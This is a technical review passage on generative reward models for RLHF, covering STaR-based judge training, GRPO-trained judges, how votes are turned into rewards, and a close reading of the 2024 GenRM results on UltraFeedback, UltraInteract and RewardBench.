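All these experiments compare training methods, and most keep the source of the labels fixed, so they do not settle whether a policy trained on AI labels handles unfamiliar prompts better or worse than one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues found that the two kinds of label performed almost equally well, but on prompts of the same kind as the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, still relies on that study to say that AI feedback can match human feedback. The review also warns that bias, overconfidence or distribution shift in the AI judge can distort what the policy learns. A literature search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that train comparable policies on human and AI labels and then test them on unfamiliar prompts.

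A zero-shot judge might handle unfamiliar prompts better because it has never adapted to a narrow preference dataset, and its pretraining covers far more subjects than any set of human comparisons. But it might also do worse, because its systematic preferences carry over to new subjects, where there may be no human labels to expose them. To test these arguments, researchers would need to train both policies on the same prompts and answer pairs, then have people who supplied none of the labels judge the policies' answers to new prompts.

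## How does a generative reward model learn human preferences and produce AI labels?

Developers can combine human labels with an AI judge. Mahan and colleagues start with a zero-shot judge, as RLAIF does, and train it on the preference labels that RLHF would use for a scalar reward model. They reasoned that scalar reward models fit familiar data well but perform badly on unfamiliar data, while zero-shot judges are more robust but their judgments may not match users' preferences. Training on the labels is meant to fix this mismatch while preserving the judge's general knowledge.

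### Training the verdict

The starting judge was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a prompt adapted from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chat assistants. The prompt contains the user's request and two answers, marked A and B. It lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. The team removed the original prompt's tie option, so the judge must pick A or B.

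The simplest version is a direct judge, which replies with a single letter. Write g for the judge, x for the request, y₁ and y₂ for the answers, and v for the letter that the label marks as correct. Training minimises

L = −log g(v | x, y₁, y₂)

averaged over all preference pairs. This is ordinary next-token prediction, where the next token happens to be a verdict. If the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. A scalar reward model learns from the same labels, but its new head starts out knowing nothing. The direct judge keeps the language model's own output layer, so it can already give a verdict before training begins, and it reads both answers together.

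A reasoning judge writes a rationale r before the verdict. The probability of the whole text is the probability of the rationale times the probability of the verdict given that rationale, so the loss has two terms:

L = −log g(r | x, y₁, y₂) − log g(v | x, y₁, y₂, r)

If a rationale is 200 tokens long and the verdict is one token, 200 of the 201 tokens the judge learns to predict belong to the rationale. Most of the training therefore teaches the judge to write rationales, so the quality of the rationales it learns from matters a great deal. Because preference datasets seldom include rationales, a model has to write them.

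### Where the rationales come from

Mahan and colleagues adapt the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model attempts problems with known answers, writing out its reasoning, and then trains on the attempts that reached the correct answers. For a judge, the problem is a preference pair and the known answer is the label.

One pair in the paper asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B names sharks, whales and dolphins. A is better because the user asked for two, but the zero-shot judge chose B, praising its detail. Suppose a judge writes eight rationales for this pair, and five end in A and three in B. The methods would use the pair as follows:

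| Method | Trains on | If all eight had chosen A | If all eight had chosen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | The letter A | The letter A | The letter A |
| STaR-SFT | The five rationales for A | Eight rationales | Nothing |
| STaR-DPO | Up to 15 pairings of a rationale for A with one for B | Nothing | Nothing |
| Post-rationalization | New rationales written to justify A | The same | The same |

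STaR-SFT applies the two-part loss above to the five correct rationales and their verdicts, and leaves out the three wrong ones. Because the judge generated those five rationales, it already assigns them fairly high probability, so training on them may change little.

STaR-DPO also uses the mistakes. It applies the DPO loss from the first section, with two judgments of the same pair in place of two answers to the same prompt. Let r⁺ and v⁺ be a rationale and verdict that agree with the label, r⁻ and v⁻ a rationale and verdict that do not, and g₀ a frozen copy of the judge. With c standing for the request and both answers, the loss is

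L = −log σ( β log[ g(r⁺, v⁺ | c) / g₀(r⁺, v⁺ | c) ] − β log[ g(r⁻, v⁻ | c) / g₀(r⁻, v⁻ | c) ] )

The equation in the paper lacks the leading minus sign. At the start of training, g and g₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The team set β to 1, so if training raises the log-probability of the correct judgment by 1 and lowers that of the incorrect one by 1, the loss falls to 0.13.

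STaR-DPO needs at least one right and one wrong verdict on the same pair, so it trains mostly on pairs that the judge answers inconsistently. Eight attempts at a pair have a 98% chance of producing both kinds of verdict if the judge is right 62.5% of the time on that pair, but only an 8% chance if it is right 99% of the time.

In post-rationalization, the model receives the label and explains why the preferred answer is better. The original STaR method does this only for problems the model fails to solve. Mahan and colleagues used post-rationalization to train a separate version of the judge, again with the two-part loss. The model sees the label only when writing the rationale, and the judge then learns to produce the same text from the request and answers alone. Every pair yields training material this way, including those the judge always gets wrong.

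The disadvantage of post-rationalization is that a model given the verdict can justify it without weighing the answers. Mahan and colleagues suspect that such rationales differ too much from those the judge would write unaided, and that the judge returns to its own style on unfamiliar pairs. Their experiment cannot isolate this cause, because they trained the post-rationalization judge at twenty times STaR-SFT's learning rate.

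The STaR versions are trained in three rounds. The team divided each dataset into three equal parts, about 20,000 pairs each for UltraFeedback. The starting judge writes rationales for the first part and trains on them. The updated judge does the same with the second part, and the judge from that round does the same with the third. Rationales from earlier rounds are not reused, which keeps the training text close to what the current judge would write. However, each pair is used in only one round, so the better judge of the third round never retries pairs that the starting judge got wrong. The paper does not state how many rationales the judge wrote for each pair.

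### From votes to a reward

The five votes for A in the ocean example give A a vote share of 0.625. A direct judge can produce the same figure without voting. If it assigns a probability of 0.60 to the letter A and 0.36 to B, rescaling the two to add up to one gives 0.625 for A. A developer creates a preference label by taking the more probable answer, here A. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, which the developer calculates by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula.

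If P is the probability that y₁ beats y₂, the formula makes P / (1 − P) equal to exp(r₁ − r₂), and taking the logarithm gives

r₁ − r₂ = log( P / (1 − P) ).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of P, which for the ocean pair is log(0.625 / 0.375), or about 0.51. The reward would be zero if the judge were evenly split, and about −0.51 if it favoured B by the same margin.

A reward difference is enough to train a policy. Mahan and colleagues note that earlier RLHF work already subtracted the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, either written by a person or sampled from the fine-tuned model. By the identity above, this training maximised the log-odds that the policy's answer beats the reference. A generative reward model can directly estimate the probability that the policy's answer wins by comparing the two answers, and a developer can give PPO the corresponding log-odds in place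 of a scalar score.

A reward based on votes is coarse. Eight votes allow only nine possible shares, and a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, so a developer has to cap the reward or use token probabilities. A judge with no preference between the two answers would still give A at least five of eight votes by chance 36% of the time. With 32 votes, the number Mahan and colleagues used for their main results, A would get at least that share about 11% of the time. Each vote requires a whole rationale, whereas a scalar reward model needs to process each answer only once.

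Mahan and colleagues call their objective "strictly more general" than Bradley-Terry because it doesn't assume that each answer has a score. In a Bradley-Terry model of ten answers to one prompt, nine score differences determine the probabilities for all 45 pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model must give A an 88% chance of beating C. A judge that evaluates each pair separately can give any probability for A against C, including the values below 50% that circular preferences require. It can also reproduce every pattern that Bradley-Terry allows.

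A generative judge's preference can depend on the order in which it sees two responses. Under Bradley-Terry, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A always add up to one. A generative judge, however, may give A a 0.625 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. Someone then has to average the two probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did.

The judge also loses some of its generality when it is used to train a policy against a single reference answer. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and C is the reference. The reward is 0.85 for B and −0.85 for A, so training favours B over A although most people prefer A. Mahan and colleagues mention an alternative that needs no reference, in which the judge compares pairs of the policy's own answers and an online preference method trains the policy on the resulting labels.

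### How this joins RLHF and RLAIF

People compare a limited number of answers, and their labels train the judge. The judge then compares answers for new prompts, producing the AI preference labels that train the policy. A developer can store these labels for DPO or compute rewards from them during reinforcement learning.

Like an ordinary RLHF reward model, a generative reward model grades answers that no person has read. But it starts as a working RLAIF judge, with criteria in its prompt, and training on human labels then adjusts it. In the STaR versions, each training example also combines human and AI feedback. The human label gives the choice between A and B, the model generates the reasoning, and the choice determines which reasoning the judge learns to imitate.

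The 2024 experiments tested only part of this plan. They measured how often the judges picked the labelled answer, but did not train a policy on their verdicts. The labels in UltraFeedback, the main dataset of general requests, came from an AI model, although the paper presents the method as learning from people. The training procedure is the same for both kinds of label, but results on UltraFeedback cannot show how well a judge learns from human labelers' noisier choices.

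### Related designs from 2024

Three other teams published similar ideas in August 2024. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to check solutions to mathematics and word-manipulation problems. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a critique and then converts it to a scalar score. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge without any human preference labels. The designs differ mainly in where the labels and rationales come from:

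| Design | Model reads | Source of labels | Source of rationales | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues | Two answers | Preference dataset | Mainly the judge itself | Verdict |
| Zhang and colleagues | One solution | Whether the solution is correct | A model that sees a reference solution | Probability of "Yes" |
| Ankner and colleagues | One answer | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B, then the model itself | A number |
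| Wang and colleagues | Two answers | How the pair was made | Another model in the first round, then the judge itself | Verdict |

The model in *Generative Verifiers*, which its developers also call GenRM, answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability of "Yes". The reasoning version writes a step-by-step check first, and the final score is the average over 32 such checks. Zhang and colleagues also train the model to write correct solutions itself, adding that loss with a weight λ:

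L = L(verifying) + λ · L(solving)

The idea is that practice at solving problems helps a model check solutions, and the other way round.

A problem about a man who replaces a $60 cable package illustrates the benefit of reasoning. He buys one streaming service for $10 and two others that cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the two discounted services at $8 instead of $16, and concludes that he saves $42. A conventional verifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier recalculated the discounted price and gave the solution 0.0015. The example was hand-picked, but it shows the kind of small error that a model may miss when it has to produce a score immediately.

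Zhang and colleagues were wary of STaR's filter. With only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses will be right half the time, and the filter will then keep its worthless rationale. In the ocean example, suppose all the wrong verdicts came from guesses. Three wrong guesses suggest about three lucky ones, so perhaps only two of the five rationales that STaR-SFT keeps contain sound reasoning. The team therefore gave the model writing the rationales a reference solution so it could find the actual mistake, and still applied the filter afterward. The verifier never sees this reference during its own training. Mahan and colleagues note that the approach needs reference solutions for the training problems, and requests for a comforting message or a short story don't have them.

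Ankner and colleagues keep the scalar head. Their model reads a request and one answer, writes a critique, and passes all three through the head to get a reward. The model first learns to imitate critiques written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the originals. Finally, the team trains the whole network, including the head, on the sum of the usual Bradley-Terry loss and λ times the loss for predicting the critique. The second term stops the model from forgetting how to write critiques.

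When the team skipped the replacement step and trained the head on the larger model's critiques, the win rate of best-of-16 sampling fell by 3.3 percentage points for their 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The head should be trained on its own model's critiques because those are what it receives in use. This result supports Mahan and colleagues' suspicion about borrowed rationales, although the architecture is different. Because the model outputs one score per answer, it retains Bradley-Terry's assumptions, including that preferences are never circular.

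*Self-Taught Evaluators* creates pairs of answers whose labels are known in advance. A language model answers a user's instruction normally. It then writes a related but different instruction and a good answer to that one. The second answer is well written but doesn't do what the user asked, so the first should be preferred. Zeng and colleagues had built many of LLMBar's adversarial pairs in much the same way, to test judges rather than train them.

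The team made such pairs from 20,582 reasoning prompts and sampled 15 judgments of each pair. They kept one randomly chosen correct judgment per pair, dropped pairs with none, and balanced the number of verdicts for A and B so that the judge could not learn to favour a position. After each round, they used the improved judge to write new judgments of the same pairs, then trained the original Llama 3 70B Instruct on them. A pair dropped in one round can return in a later one if the improved judge gets it right, so the training set can grow. Mahan and colleagues instead keep training the same judge and move on to new pairs.

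After five rounds, the judge scored 88.3% on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, up from 75.4% before training. A judge trained with a similar procedure on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, scored 85.6%. The datasets differ in size and subject as well as in the source of their labels, so the comparison doesn't show that constructed labels are better than human ones. The construction method trains a judge to detect when an answer misses the request. It helps much less with choosing between two answers that both do what the user wanted, where human taste matters more.

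### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In 2025, several teams replaced STaR's few rounds of sampling with continuous reinforcement learning. A judgment can be checked against a label, just as a mathematics solution can be checked against a known answer, so the GRPO methods that had recently improved mathematical reasoning could also train judges. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues called this the mainstream approach to training generative reward models.

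The judge takes the policy's place in GRPO. It writes a group of judgments for one pair, and each is rewarded according to whether its verdict matches the label. In the ocean example, suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so GRPO gives each of the five correct judgments a value of +0.77 and each of the three incorrect ones −1.29. Every token in a judgment gets that judgment's value, including those in the rationale. Rewards of 1 and −1 would produce the same values after this normalisation. If all eight verdicts agree, the values are zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, as with STaR-DPO. But GRPO updates the judge after each small batch, and the judge then writes new judgments, so it learns from its current mistakes.

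*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek's generative reward model. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 rather than picking a winner, so it can handle one answer, two or many in the same format. Before scoring, it writes principles suited to the request and then a critique based on them. A preliminary test suggested that the choice of principles matters. On difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. When the team supplied principles that had already led GPT-4o to correct judgments, the score rose to 68.0%. The team used the correct labels to select those principles, so this last result shows what good principles could achieve rather than what a judge can do alone.

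Liu and colleagues first train the judge on filtered examples. The judge attempts each case several times, and they discard the wrong attempts. They also discard cases that the judge gets right every time, because these are too easy. For some cases they add a hint that names the best answer, much as post-rationalization does. They noticed that critiques written with hints sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, and saw this as a reason to add reinforcement learning.

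In that second stage, a judgment of several answers receives a reward of 1 if it scores the labelled best answer strictly higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. For a single answer, the score must equal the correct one. A stronger KL penalty, rather than a separate reward, keeps the output in the required format. Once trained, the judge can score the same answers several times in shuffled order and add up the results. Eight rounds give totals between 8 and 80, which separate close answers more finely than a single score from 1 to 10.

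In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the full reasoning ability of an ordinary instruction-following model. They first had stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explain why the labelled answer was better, and trained the judge on about 8,700 of these explanations. This post-rationalization by a stronger model may not match the judge's own reasoning. They also worried that the judge would overfit to patterns in the explanations, so they then trained it with GRPO, again with rewards of 1 and −1. For models that had already learned to reason at length, they used GRPO alone.

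The prompt for *RM-R1* makes the judge classify each request before comparing the answers. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them, then applies them. The training data therefore doesn't need to include reference solutions, but a judge that cannot solve a problem will check the answers against a wrong solution.

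In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) built judgment tasks from prompts with and without checkable answers. A request for advice has no correct answer, but it can become a checkable task if the judge has to choose between two responses and one is known to be better. The rewards encourage the judge to think before deciding and discourage biased judgments. The team trained one version that compares pairs and another that scores single answers. They report that their models learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers for comparison, and recheck whether each response was correct.

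All three recipes reward the verdict but not the rationale directly, so they can still reward the lucky guesses that concerned Zhang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues measured how common these are on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. Among verdicts that matched the human choice, they counted the critique as flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. In mathematics, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare, because numerical answers are hard to guess. The percentages for judges may be too high, since a critique counted as sound only if it resembled the human one, and two people can prefer the same answer for different reasons.

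They address this by rewarding the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. A wrong verdict earns 0, while a correct one earns 1 plus a bonus if the critique's main points overlap enough with those of the human critique. Human critiques are expensive, so the team also trained a second model to predict this reward for pairs that have only a label, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed.

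*EnGRICH* (2026), published this month, also adds human critiques to the training of judges, and compares its method with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. To grade a judge's reasoning, GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback on a pair into a checklist of three to seven points and matches the judge's claims to them. The score is twice the number of matches divided by the number of claims plus the number of checklist points. If a critique makes four claims and three of them match points on a five-point checklist, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. Extra claims lower the score unless they match further points, so a judge cannot do well by listing every possible fault.

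## What did the 2024 GenRM experiments find on familiar and unfamiliar data?

Mahan and colleagues trained each judge on one dataset, then measured how often it picked the answer labelled as better, both on held-out pairs from that dataset and on RewardBench, whose prompts, answers and labels come from elsewhere. Every model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so model size and pretraining cannot explain the differences between methods.

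The experiments compared the direct judge and three reasoning judges (STaR-SFT, STaR-DPO and post-rationalization) with the untrained zero-shot judge and two conventional reward models. One was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The other, PairRM, reads both answers together, as a generative judge does, but outputs a numerical comparison instead of text.

The experiments repeated the comparison with two training sets. The first, UltraFeedback, has about 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests. The second, UltraInteract, contains problems in mathematics, code and logic, some of which involve several turns and access to tools. The main results for generative judges use the majority vote of 32 sampled judgments for each pair.

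### What RewardBench contains

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Mahan and colleagues used its four main sections, which hold 2,985 pairs:

| Section | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or rated higher | From a weaker model, or rated lower |
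| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Usually looks good but misses the request |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal in 490 pairs, a helpful reply in 250 | The reverse |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code or a correct solution | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |

Random guessing would score 50%. Chat is easy, and the ten highest-ranked open models in the 2024 paper all scored above 96% on it. Chat Hard consists almost entirely of the 419 LLMBar pairs described earlier. In Safety, a judge that always preferred the refusal would score 66%, so a judge can get a respectable score there with little ability to tell good responses from bad. In Reasoning, the two versions of a program often differ by only one or two tokens. Reasoning has 447 mathematics pairs and 984 code pairs, but the scoring weights the two subjects equally.

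### Training on general requests

After training on UltraFeedback, the models scored as follows. A dash marks a result that the paper shows only in a chart.

| Model | UltraFeedback test pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge, verdict only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Zero-shot judge with reasoning | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 73–74% | – |
| PairRM | 73–74% | – |
| Direct judge | 73–74% | 78.9% |
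| STaR-SFT | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Post-rationalization | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% |

On familiar pairs, most of the trained models scored about the same. The exception was STaR-SFT, which did no better than the zero-shot judge it started from, probably because it trains on judgments that the judge was already likely to write. STaR-DPO started from the same model and used the same learning rate, but it also learned from incorrect judgments and gained about six points.

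Mahan and colleagues give two RewardBench scores for the reasoning zero-shot judge in different passages, 75.2% and 77.8%, and use the higher one when they compare the judge with STaR-DPO. STaR-DPO's score of 81.9% matches the second of its three training rounds in the appendix, where the third round reached 82.6%. STaR-DPO ranks first and the direct judge second whichever figures are used, but STaR-SFT ranks below the reasoning judge if that judge's score is 77.8% and above it if the score is 75.2%.

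Before training, reasoning added about 15 points on both tests. Training then closed most of that gap. The direct judge, which writes no reasoning, rose from 60.6% to 78.9% on RewardBench, slightly ahead of the zero-shot reasoning judge and three points behind STaR-DPO.

Most of those three points came from Safety. The direct judge did about as well as STaR-DPO on the other sections. On Safety, STaR-DPO scored 91.0%, while PairRM, the best of the models that write no reasoning, scored 81.8%. If the four sections count equally, a 9.2-point gap in one adds 2.3 points to the overall score.

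Safety was also where the training data gave the least guidance. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) did not specifically add safety conversations to its dataset. The paper also introduced UltraRM, a scalar reward model trained on UltraFeedback and three older preference datasets. On RewardBench, UltraRM scored the refusal higher only 18% of the time when the request was dangerous and 21% when it was offensive. When a harmless request merely contained alarming words, it correctly scored the helpful reply higher 94.8% of the time. Lambert and colleagues interpret this pattern as a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

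A reasoning judge describes both answers before it chooses, which may help it use what Llama had already learned about harmful requests. That would explain the Safety result, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

### Training on reasoning problems

Training on UltraInteract separated the methods much more sharply:

| Model | UltraInteract test pairs | RewardBench Reasoning | Other RewardBench sections |
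|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge with reasoning | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | About 94% | Below 50% | – |
| PairRM | About 94% | – | – |
| Direct judge | – | 70.8% | – |
| STaR-DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |

On familiar pairs, STaR-DPO was nearly four percentage points less accurate than the conventional models. It made about 60% more errors, 9.8 in every hundred pairs compared with about six.

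On RewardBench's Reasoning section, STaR-DPO was the only one of these trained models to beat the zero-shot judge. The direct judge scored almost six points below the zero-shot judge, and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. The zero-shot judge scored highest on the other three sections, so even STaR-DPO lost some general ability by training on reasoning problems alone. That loss was much smaller than its gain on familiar pairs. By the break-even formula in this report's second section, a developer would choose the zero-shot judge over STaR-DPO only if more than about 88% of the work resembled those other three sections and the rest resembled UltraInteract.

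The Bradley-Terry result is peculiar because UltraInteract and the Reasoning section both cover mathematics and code, and both draw on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The answers differed more than the subjects did. A model that had learned nothing useful about the new answers would score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that the model had learned to prefer worse answers.

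Style is one possible cause. In UltraInteract, language models wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions, working step by step. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 the incorrect one. *AceMath* (2024), which introduces mathematics models and tests reward models, cites a finding that the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites a related warning that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. A reward model that favoured long, detailed solutions would therefore tend to choose GPT-4's incorrect ones, while a model that favoured short solutions could score well without checking any mathematics.

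Scalar reward models can do well on this section when they have broader training data. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, introduced UltraInteract and trained a scalar model, Eurus-RM-7B, on a mixture of UltraInteract, UltraFeedback and a small safety dataset. They also added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for the UltraInteract pairs:

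L = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ ) − log σ( r⁺ ) − log σ( −r⁻ )

where r⁺ is the score of the correct solution and r⁻ the score of the incorrect one. The first term only requires the correct solution to score higher. The other two push its score up and the incorrect solution's score down, whatever the difference between them.

In Lambert and colleagues' results, Eurus-RM-7B scored 86.3% on Reasoning, close to STaR-DPO's 87.2%. Its average over the four sections was 82.8%, about the same as the best STaR-DPO judge's. This is not a controlled comparison, because Eurus-RM-7B had a different starting model, a different loss and far more training pairs. But it suggests that narrow training data caused much of the Bradley-Terry model's collapse, and that a developer with access to broader data could address the problem by training on it, without switching to a generative judge.

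### Where the "10–45%" comes from

According to the paper's abstract, generative reward models outperform Bradley-Terry models by 10–45% on out-of-distribution tasks. Judging by the other ranges in the abstract, these are more likely relative gains (the difference between two scores divided by the lower one) than percentage points.

The abstract puts the trained judge's advantage over the zero-shot judge at 9–31% on familiar data and 2–6% on unfamiliar data. These ranges can be reproduced from STaR-DPO's scores:

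| Training data | Test data | STaR-DPO | Zero-shot judge | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 73.9% | 67.8% | 9% |
| UltraInteract | Familiar | 90.2% | 68.8% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 82.6% | 77.8% | 6% |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench | 79.2% | 77.8% | 2% |

If "10–45%" is also a relative gain, the Bradley-Terry model scored about 75% (82.6 / 1.10) on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback and about 55% (79.2 / 1.45) after training on UltraInteract. The differences are then about 8 and 25 percentage points. The 45% cannot be a relative gain on the Reasoning section alone, because the Bradley-Terry model scored below 50% there and STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, a relative gain of more than 74%.

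The upper figure therefore describes reward models that were trained only on reasoning problems and then had to judge chat and safety as well. Few developers would build a general reward model that way. The lower figure is the relevant one for a model trained on general requests, and the direct judge accounts for about half of it. The direct judge scored 78.9% without writing a rationale, roughly four points above the estimated Bradley-Terry score. Reading both answers together is not enough to explain those four points, since PairRM does that too and the direct judge still beat it overall. Keeping the language model's own output layer may have helped.

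The 55% estimate can also be used to work out when STaR-DPO is the better choice for a developer who has only UltraInteract data. The Bradley-Terry model scores about 4 points higher than STaR-DPO on familiar pairs but about 25 points lower on RewardBench, so STaR-DPO is better once more than about 13% of the pairs to be judged resemble those in RewardBench.

### Better on familiar pairs, worse on unfamiliar ones

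Post-rationalization provides the clearest case of a judge that improves on its own test set while getting worse elsewhere. The appendix gives the scores after each of the three rounds of training on UltraInteract:

| Round | Post-rationalization, UltraInteract | Post-rationalization, RewardBench | STaR-DPO, UltraInteract | STaR-DPO, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | 68.6% | 86.5% | 78.0% |
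| 2 | 88.6% | 61.4% | 88.4% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 58.2% | 90.2% | 79.2% |

Based on UltraInteract results alone, the post-rationalization judge seemed worth training further and slightly better than STaR-DPO. On RewardBench, however, it ended 21 points behind STaR-DPO and almost 20 points below the zero-shot judge it started from. The pattern was milder in the UltraFeedback runs, where accuracy on familiar pairs stayed at around 73% while the RewardBench score fell from 75.8% to 69.5%.

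Both judges write a rationale before the verdict, so reasoning alone does not protect a judge from distribution shift. Mahan and colleagues hypothesize that the training rationales were off-policy, meaning too unlike the judge's own writing.

A second experiment offers mixed support. The team ran STaR-SFT again on UltraFeedback, but took the first round's rationales from a stronger model and let the judge write its own from then on:

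| Source of first-round rationales | UltraFeedback, after round 1 | UltraFeedback, after round 3 | RewardBench, after round 1 | RewardBench, after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 68.6% | 67.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 | 62.9% | 71.7% | 69.6% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 69.6% | 77.1% | 63.4% |

The GPT-4 row fits the off-policy hypothesis well. Training on GPT-4's rationales lowered the judge's scores on both tests, and two rounds of training on its own rationales more than reversed the loss. A judge trained on GPT-4's rationales throughout stayed at 62.6% and 70.5%. In the Llama 70B row, training on the other model's rationales did not lower the scores at first, but the RewardBench score then fell by almost 14 points during the rounds in which the judge trained on its own rationales. The off-policy hypothesis does not explain this drop, and Mahan and colleagues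 understate it when they call it "somewhat worse generalization".

The post-rationalization judge's much higher learning rate could also explain its decline, since large updates can erase a model's general abilities while fitting it to the training data.

Part of the problem may be that the post-rationalization judge learned to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards. After the third round on UltraInteract, it scored 90.4% on familiar pairs with one judgment and 90.8% with a vote over 32. On RewardBench, voting made no difference. STaR-DPO gained almost five points from voting on each test. Voting helps only when repeated judgments of the same pair disagree, so the post-rationalization judge had probably come to give the same verdict whatever rationale it wrote.

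### One judgment instead of 32

Voting also accounts for much of STaR-DPO's advantage over the direct judge. The final STaR-DPO judges scored as follows with one judgment per pair and with a majority of 32:

| Training data | Test data | One judgment | Majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.1% | 73.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| UltraInteract | UltraInteract | 85.6% | 90.2% |
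| UltraInteract | RewardBench | 74.4% | 79.2% |

With a single judgment, the reasoning judge trained on UltraFeedback scored 79.2% on RewardBench, compared with 78.9% for the direct judge. On a test of 2,985 pairs, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the two are indistinguishable. For general requests, reasoning improved the overall score only when the judge wrote 32 rationales for each pair, which takes much more compute than the direct judge, which needs no repeated sampling. Few developers would want to use that much compute during reinforcement learning, when a reward model grades a very large number of answers.

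The evidence for reasoning is stronger after training on UltraInteract, though it also weakens there when STaR-DPO is scored on single judgments. Its accuracy on familiar pairs then drops to more than eight points below that of the conventional models. Its RewardBench score drops to 74.4%, which is still far above the roughly 55% estimated for the Bradley-Terry model but below the zero-shot judge's 77.8%, a figure that probably includes voting.

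### Who decided which answers were better

Neither of the two training sets contains human preference labels.

For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues gathered about 64,000 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each rating. It saw all four answers together, which kept its standards more consistent. The preference labels come from these ratings, so an accuracy of 74% on UltraFeedback means agreeing with GPT-4 74% of the time.

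Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against people's. Three students compared 400 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and three other sources. They could call a tie, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other, and with the students' majority 68.6% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 is a reasonable stand-in for a single rater.

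Each label in UltraInteract records which of two attempts at a problem was correct. Yuan and colleagues chose about 86,000 problems, all with known solutions, and concentrated on those that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to solve. They sampled correct and incorrect attempts from language models and paired them, which produced about 220,000 pairs. They considered it an advantage that no human or model had to state a preference.

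These labels suit STaR's filter unusually well because they rest on known solutions. If a hurried labeler instead chose the worse of two answers, STaR-SFT would discard the sound rationales and keep the unsound ones, and STaR-DPO would train the judge away from the sound ones. Every method learns from mislabelled pairs, but a scalar model learns only the wrong choice, while a reasoning judge also learns bad arguments for it. The 2024 experiments don't show how much this matters with real human labels.

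People verified RewardBench's pairs, but most have an answer that is right for a definite reason, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a judge notices errors, missed instructions and unsafe replies, rather than whether it shares people's tastes. The full benchmark has a fifth section, Prior Sets, with about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets, including human comparisons of summaries and of helpful replies. Lambert and colleagues gave it half weight, partly because the labels are noisy, and they note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on such data to 60–70%. Mahan and colleagues left this section out, although it was the part of RewardBench closest to ordinary human taste.

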